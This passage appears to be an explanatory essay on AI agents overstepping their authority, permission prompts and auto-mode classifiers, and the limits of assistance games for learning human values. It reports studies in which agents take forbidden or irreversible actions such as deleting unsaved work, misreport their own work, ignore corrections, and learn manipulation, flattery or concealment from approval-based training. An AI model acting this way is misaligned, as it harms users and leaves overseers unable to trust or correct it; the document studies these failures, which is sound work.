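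Nobody has measured how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them, but their results don't support this. They built their test tasks from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious text. They also counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate for programming agents, 19.5%, but its tasks were also designed to bring out this behaviour.

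Telling an agent its limits can make it much less likely to overstep them. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the same harmless programming tasks with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did something out of scope in 0% of tasks with the statement and 17.1% without it.

### Did asking keep agents within bounds?

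In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents could contact a simulated user at any time. Agents contacted the user before finishing in 32% of runs, with rates ranging from 8% for Gemini to 46% for Claude. Runs in which the agent asked a question had fewer oversteps for every model and harness, and the association remained after controlling for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type.

This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because an agent may ask more on tasks where it is already careful. The simulated user was also ideal because it refused every forbidden proposal, even one buried in a longer message.

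When agents both asked a question and overstepped, they usually asked too late. Agents overstepped in 313 of the 2,248 runs in which they asked something, and in 68% of those 313, every question came after the first overstep, when the user could only object. Agents asked first and overstepped anyway in at most 99 runs, or 4% of the runs with a question. That figure makes asking look somewhat more effective than it is, because an agent that never oversteps has the whole run in which to ask.

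An agent can sometimes find out whether it has authority by reading the rules, without interrupting anyone. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a November test of agents in simulated companies, found that agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of runs. But in 33% of the runs where they lacked authority, they did harm before they had enough evidence to know they lacked it. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 7%, and it looked up the policy before acting in 93% of runs. When the four strongest set-ups had enough evidence before acting, they made the right decision in at least 97% of the cases where they lacked authority, so most of their remaining problem is acting before they have that evidence.

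### Who stops whom in real work?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. It defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts work until it stops or the user interrupts. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

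Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval for an action in 11%. Most of the other common stops were to get test results or passwords.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic found, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Baumann and colleagues call the gap between their figure and Anthropic's surprising. The two groups studied different users and classified stops differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often programming agents ask in general.

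Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why asking more questions would have prevented only some of these problems. They used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. An episode could involve more than one problem.

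| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a limit or rule the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |

Unclear instructions contributed to 15% of the episodes, and failure to follow clear ones contributed to 36%. Yue's experience therefore seems to be a dramatic case of a common problem. Some developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking.

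In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about broken rules.

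Users who complain about agents seem to mind them acting without permission more than asking unnecessary questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures and found 276 in which an agent took a consequential step without permission, compared with 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. However, people may not bother to report an annoyance as small as an unnecessary question.

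### Do agents keep to a correction?

Only 9% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. The 3% figure is probably too low, because the researchers identified problems from developers' objections and so missed any that an agent fixed before someone noticed. Problems also often recurred. After a session with a problem, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one.

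In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents apply past corrections to new tasks. They took corrections from real programming sessions, such as an order to clean up temporary files, and wrote 19 tasks in which those preferences applied but the request didn't mention them. Six models then did the tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
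|---|---|
| Only the new request | 32% |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 43% |
| All the rules, written out in its instructions | 55% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on whether it had followed them | 70% |

Agents broke nearly half the rules even when they could see all of them. Some acknowledged a correction and repeated it in their plan, then didn't carry it out. Agents can therefore break an instruction without losing it, and a larger memory might not have saved Yue's inbox. The test covered only 29 preferences, but a larger experiment with simulated users also favoured checks. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 39% of the applicable preferences with Zhou and colleagues' full system and 82% with the best competing memory system. On another set, the rates were much closer, at 13% and 16%.

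Telling the assistant never to drill into the cabinets therefore helps the homeowner but is not enough. Having separate software check each booking against that rule would be safer.

### Why people approve without reading

Making an agent ask before every action is a weaker safeguard when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting inattention as approval fatigue.

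Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test this more directly, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through a programming session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

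Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. At the testers' average rate, the user would stop one or two of the dangerous commands, and would also have to read or ignore 990 harmless requests. In the off-switch game, a person who approves everything adds no safety, and these testers came close to doing that. But they were working in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own projects.

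Many users had already stopped approving actions individually. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's earlier data suggest that experienced users replace some of this checking with supervision. They let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. This supervision works only if users can stop the agent, and Yue's stop command failed.

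### Saving questions for the steps that matter

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode. A second model, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. This applies the earlier rule that asking is more useful when a mistake would do more damage.

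The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison agrees that it beats constant confirmation but points out that it let 11% through. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and the company was assessing its own product. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

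Other developers have made similar changes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode lead to an interruption.

A classifier of this kind mainly replaces permission prompts. Anthropic handles clarification separately, by training Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. It builds some limits on Claude's authority into the software rather than relying on that training. The classifier should never, for example, approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

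Blocking dangerous actions doesn't show an agent which safe action the user wants. It could also miss many oversteps, since 37% of those in Zhang and colleagues' study caused no direct harm. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests, which suggests they pay attention when the agent shows them a whole plan, though plans may simply be wrong more often than single commands. A plan shows the user what the agent thinks the goal is, so one review can correct the goal and settle what the agent may do. The homeowner could approve a plan for strip lights on Monday, and the assistant would then need to interrupt again only before the electrician drills.

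## Can repeated interaction capture values as well as task goals?

When an assistant asks which of two files to delete, the user normally knows the answer and will soon notice if the assistant deletes the wrong one. Values are harder to ask about. An assistant might ask a homeowner how much the family's past should count against its comfort. The answer would help decide what to do with the grandfather's cabinets and much else in the house. But the homeowner may never have considered the question, may answer it differently next month, and may never find out whether the assistant acted on the right answer.

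### One choice, three explanations

An observer cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person using a reward function $R$, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and blind spot. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour $\pi$, because there is always some planner for which $p(R) = \pi$.

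Suppose a showroom offers the homeowner a new kitchen at a bargain price, and the homeowner keeps the old cabinets. Here are three explanations:

- The homeowner wants to keep the cabinets and picks the best option.
- The homeowner wants nothing in particular and would have kept them regardless.
- The homeowner wants the cabinets gone and reliably picks the worst option by their own standards.

More observation can't rule out the last two, absurd as they sound. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and versions of all three still fit that behaviour. Asking the homeowner doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always picks the worst option would give a misleading answer.

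The noisily rational model has the same gap. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, and reversing the signs of both β and r changes nothing, because $(-\beta)(-r) = \beta r$. A homeowner who picks the strip lights 88% of the time could therefore like them and choose fairly well, or dislike them and choose fairly badly. The assistant concludes that the homeowner likes them only because its designers assumed that β is positive.

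Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair of reward and planner. The absurd pairs are close to the minimum length because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic pair also has to include how strongly each bias affects each choice. For example, an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They argue that this detail makes realistic pairs longer, though they don't prove it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

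They respond to their own result by noting that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation. Designers could build a small set of these into the system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Relying on a habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. Someone who reliably finds the worst option has to think as much as someone who finds the best, so the assumption counts against the third explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem.

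An assistant can usually infer what task someone wants done from a mild assumption, such as that a person who says "delete the old invoices" wants them deleted. Values are harder to infer because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the homeowner turns down a better job to stay near a parent, one observer may attribute the choice to loyalty and another to a fear of change. An assistant that assumes either explanation is assuming part of what it was supposed to learn.

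### Is there a reward function to find?

Assistance games also assume that the user knows the complete reward function. Recent work still makes this assumption, including the one-round method that Lazarski and Fisac published in July 2026. People may instead hold partial preferences, which are clear only within a simplified picture of a familiar situation.

Suppose the homeowner says that light matters most, and confirms it when the assistant asks whether they are sure. If the homeowner knows their full reward function, the assistant can act on that answer. If the answer reflects only the kitchens the homeowner has been in, the assistant should ask about cases where light comes without the things that usually accompany it, such as a bright kitchen that is too hot to use in July or that the neighbours can see into. The assistant then has to combine many such answers, and different ways of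 combining them can give different results.

People often haven't formed preferences, even about clothes. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

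Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test in which simulated users form preferences only when the assistant gives them the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When its users had to form their preferences, they ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time after five turns. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any product category. The models could search well enough, but their users learned too little to specify the item or recognise it. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which is a poor strategy when the user has never heard of the feature it is asking about.

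This is a good reason for an assistant to explain and show as well as ask. But it doesn't show whether values work the same way, because each simulated user has a target item from the start and never revises a preference once it has formed. In the study with people, any written preference counted as success, even if the person had made it up to be polite.

Some choices may have no answer to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. One of their examples is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal. Suppose the homeowner can't choose between a brighter kitchen and the cabinets, and a $50 discount on the brighter kitchen leaves them just as torn. Then no single number for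 each option can describe their preferences. If the numbers were equal, the discount would decide the choice, and if they were unequal, the homeowner would already have had a favourite.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages instead. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. They conclude that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. On this view, an assistance game is suitable for lighting the worktop for under $500, but not for deciding what a family owes its grandfather.

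*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this objection to the assistant's uncertainty, the feature of assistance games that their supporters value most. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes with numbers. Doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether they have one. An assistance game can express only the first kind, because every possibility the assistant considers is a reward function.

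A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Say the assistant considers two goals, one that puts light first and one that puts the cabinets first, and starts with even odds. Under each goal the favoured option is worth 2 and the other 0, with $\beta = 1$. The homeowner has no settled view and answers according to whatever came up last, so out of ten questions, seven answers favour light and three favour the cabinets. Each answer multiplies the odds by $e^2$ in one direction or the other, which gives

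$$e^{2(7-3)} = e^{8} \approx 2{,}981$$

The assistant is now 99.97% sure that light comes first. Nothing in its model allowed for a person who hadn't decided.

Developers could add that possibility. They could also use several separate scores for each outcome, or ranges instead of exact numbers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose one action. It can weigh the values itself, pick arbitrarily or leave the decision to the person, and he argues that the last option doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a system making thousands of decisions an hour, but in a kitchen the assistant can leave the few hard choices to the homeowner and continue with the wiring.

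Spizzirri's wider argument combines three problems. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to choose. Second, human values conflict in ways that no formula settles. Third, a capable system changes the world in which people defined their values, so words such as "consent" stop meaning what they did. He argues that the known remedy for each problem relies on something that another of the problems rules out. For example, richer data about choices would help with the first problem, but if values conflict, the data will contain the conflict too.

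Spizzirri argues that a system falls into the trap when its description of someone's values stops changing in response to that person's life. In his view, periodic retraining only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot." He wants systems whose values form and change through continuing interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. His argument depends on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's influential but disputed claim that values are incommensurable. He also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, a category that includes most of the assistants discussed so far.

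A more practical reply is to test which preferences are genuine. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that people construct on the spot from non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no view. A constructed preference still carries some information. Someone who chooses the same option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a system can reasonably use. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. An assistant that works with someone for months is well placed to check for these signs, which can't be checked from a rater's single comparison of two replies.

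### When the assistant changes the answer

Repeated checks assume that the person stays the same between them, or at least that the assistant isn't what changed them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reward parameters can change at every step, and the assistant's action affects how:

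$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person. In the ordinary assistance game, θ stays fixed, so the assistant cannot change it.

In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should obey her earlier or later instruction. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome that would have appalled her earlier self.

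In a second example of how the incentive arises, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The first two scores cancel out, and from the third onwards the system gains by having changed him. Asking Bob for new feedback doesn't undo this, because he now says he wants more.

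Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve and found problems with all of them. Five are below.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Any influence succeeds if the person approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | The system can hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
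| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them become wiser than that |
| Every possible version of the person | The system may have to do nothing |

The last rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system's doing nothing. In Bob's case, no active policy meets this condition. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives for influence but creates others. For instance, a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait because it doesn't account for the user losing trust later.

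The wording of an assistant's question can also change a person's answer without changing what the person wants. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught three groups of people the same scoring rules for a small delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved people's answers significantly towards adding up the points on the route, while the third had no significant effect.

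The effect was small, and each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with random events in the game, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" significantly shifted their answers towards judging decision quality, which the researchers hadn't intended. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a much older example, in which people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. The wording of a clarifying question can therefore influence the answer.

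Evidence suggests that ordinary conversation can do something similar with values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults a series of real dilemmas and asked them to write advice. For the second dilemma, most participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. A control group read a fixed text written by AI.

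On a standard questionnaire, people who had just talked to a model gave more priority to personal interests, and less to their obligations to others, than the control group did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, so the conversations probably changed which values came to mind rather than people's deeper values. But an assistant that discusses a decision with someone and then asks what matters to them is asking when this effect is strongest. People's opinions of the model didn't predict whose answers shifted, so asking whether the conversation felt fair wouldn't reveal the problem.

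Deliberate persuasion has longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change moral judgements had effects that persisted for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Models may also learn to manipulate users without developers intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on simulated users' approval learned manipulative strategies that standard evaluations might miss.

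Less is known about the effects of months of use. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek advice from a model every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than from personalised advice. The finding concerns people's relationship with AI more than their values, but it is a reason not to assume that users stay the same as they interact with a system.

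The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for assistance games doesn't cover preferences that react to what the players do. They also proved that learning optimal assistance has fundamental limits if an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. That result describes a worst case, since a homeowner isn't an adversary.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Iteration corrects a mistake only if somebody notices it, so some alignment researchers conclude that it will do little about the worst failures of advanced AI. Companies already fix the problems that customers complain about and engineers can see. These researchers argue that if that were enough, things would probably turn out well without special effort, so the failures that deserve attention are mostly the ones that trying a system out doesn't reveal.

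Suppose an assistant makes 100 kinds of mistake and its user can spot 80 of them. After enough rounds of correction, the user sees no mistakes and has no apparent reason to distrust the assistant, even though 20 kinds remain. Training on approval can make this worse, because a system that conceals a mistake gets the same approval as one that avoids it. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that RLHF may reward flattery and hiding information.

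Other mistakes stay hidden because nobody knows to ask about them. A homeowner who wants a warmer kitchen might be delighted when the assistant has the draughts sealed, and never ask whether the old gas heater needs that air to burn safely. Some harms also develop too slowly to show up in a trial. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it took decades of use to see how the lead was harming people.

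One reply is that iteration works to a degree, so researchers should ask how far they can extend it. Correcting 80 kinds of mistake is worth doing, and better methods might expose ten more kinds. Another reply is that AI can help people see what they would otherwise miss. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a second model caught far more of the commands than the human testers did.

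That is encouraging evidence for tasks, but the researchers knew in advance which commands were dangerous. If two assistants disagree about whether a gas heater is safe, a homeowner who can't follow either argument can still buy a carbon monoxide alarm. There is no similar test for whether someone was right to turn down a job and stay near a parent, because the consequences take years to appear and the person judging them changes in the meantime.

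Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is meant to extend human judgement by breaking a hard question into easier ones that a person or a trusted model can check. Spizzirri calls it a real advance but objects that each approved answer becomes a fixed target for the next round. A more immediate difficulty is that splitting up a question about values may only produce smaller questions about values. Those smaller questions may still be easier to answer, since someone who can't say whether a decision was right may be able to say whether an argument for it failed to consider their mother.

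### Whose values?

So far we have considered only one person, but the homeowner may have a partner, and the neighbour's bedroom faces the new lamp. Asking the user reveals what they want, but doesn't establish that their wishes should decide the matter.

People's choices alone can't show whose feelings are stronger, so someone has to decide how to compare them before adding up everyone's rewards. Suppose two members of a household would each gain 1 from replacing the cabinets, while the third would lose 10. A vote would replace the cabinets, but adding the rewards would keep them, because the total is −8. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The third person could therefore make exactly the same choices if their rewards were all a tenth as large, but the total would then be +1 and the cabinets would be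 replaced. The noisily rational model doesn't solve this, because a β ten times larger would cancel the change in rewards and predict the same choices.

Language model developers face this problem on a large scale. Spizzirri objects that RLHF usually settles conflicts between raters by majority vote or averaging, which suppresses minority values and presents the outcome as a measurement. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the same word rather than different values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Averaging their scores hides the confusion, so these raters need a clearer question.

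Deciding whose answers to count can also change what a system learns to call harmful. In experiments on two sets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiments don't show which verdicts were right.

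Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with standards for each role it fills, negotiated by the people affected, rather than try to combine people's preferences. A household assistant might follow its current user's wishes on wall colour, require both partners' agreement before destroying an heirloom, and never turn on the lights in someone else's bedroom. People already accept rules of this kind from architects and electricians whose tastes they don't share. They will disagree about the rules too, and Spizzirri points out that preferences about how to settle conflicts are themselves values. But partners who disagree about the cabinets can still agree that both must consent.

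### What the defenders reply

Supporters of assistance games can accept many of these criticisms, because researchers can replace the fixed θ and the noisily rational user, which belong to particular versions of the model. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped develop assistance games, both co-wrote Carroll and colleagues' paper on changing preferences. Better models of human behavior also produce better assistants, as the Minecraft experiments in *AssistanceZero* showed.

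The Minecraft researchers could improve their model because they had recordings of real builders and a blueprint to score the results against. There is no equivalent blueprint for a person's values, so a developer's judgement of whether a revised human model is better will again rest on assumptions about what people want and when they are mistaken.

Defenders also reply that explicit doubt is still better than a fixed target. An assistant that is unsure how much the cabinets matter has a reason to ask before anyone removes them, unlike one with a fixed score for "brightness". Spizzirri agrees that this is an improvement but thinks it leaves the basic problem in place. The benefit lasts only as long as the doubt, as the debate over fully updated deference showed, and it covers only the possibilities in the assistant's model. Adding "the homeowner hasn't decided" to those possibilities would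 be a modest change, and it would give the assistant a reason to leave the cabinets alone while it fits the lights.

Carroll and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a rule for deciding which version of a person an assistant should serve. They are still cautiously optimistic because people regularly help friends whose wishes are changing, in ways those friends find acceptable, without such a rule.
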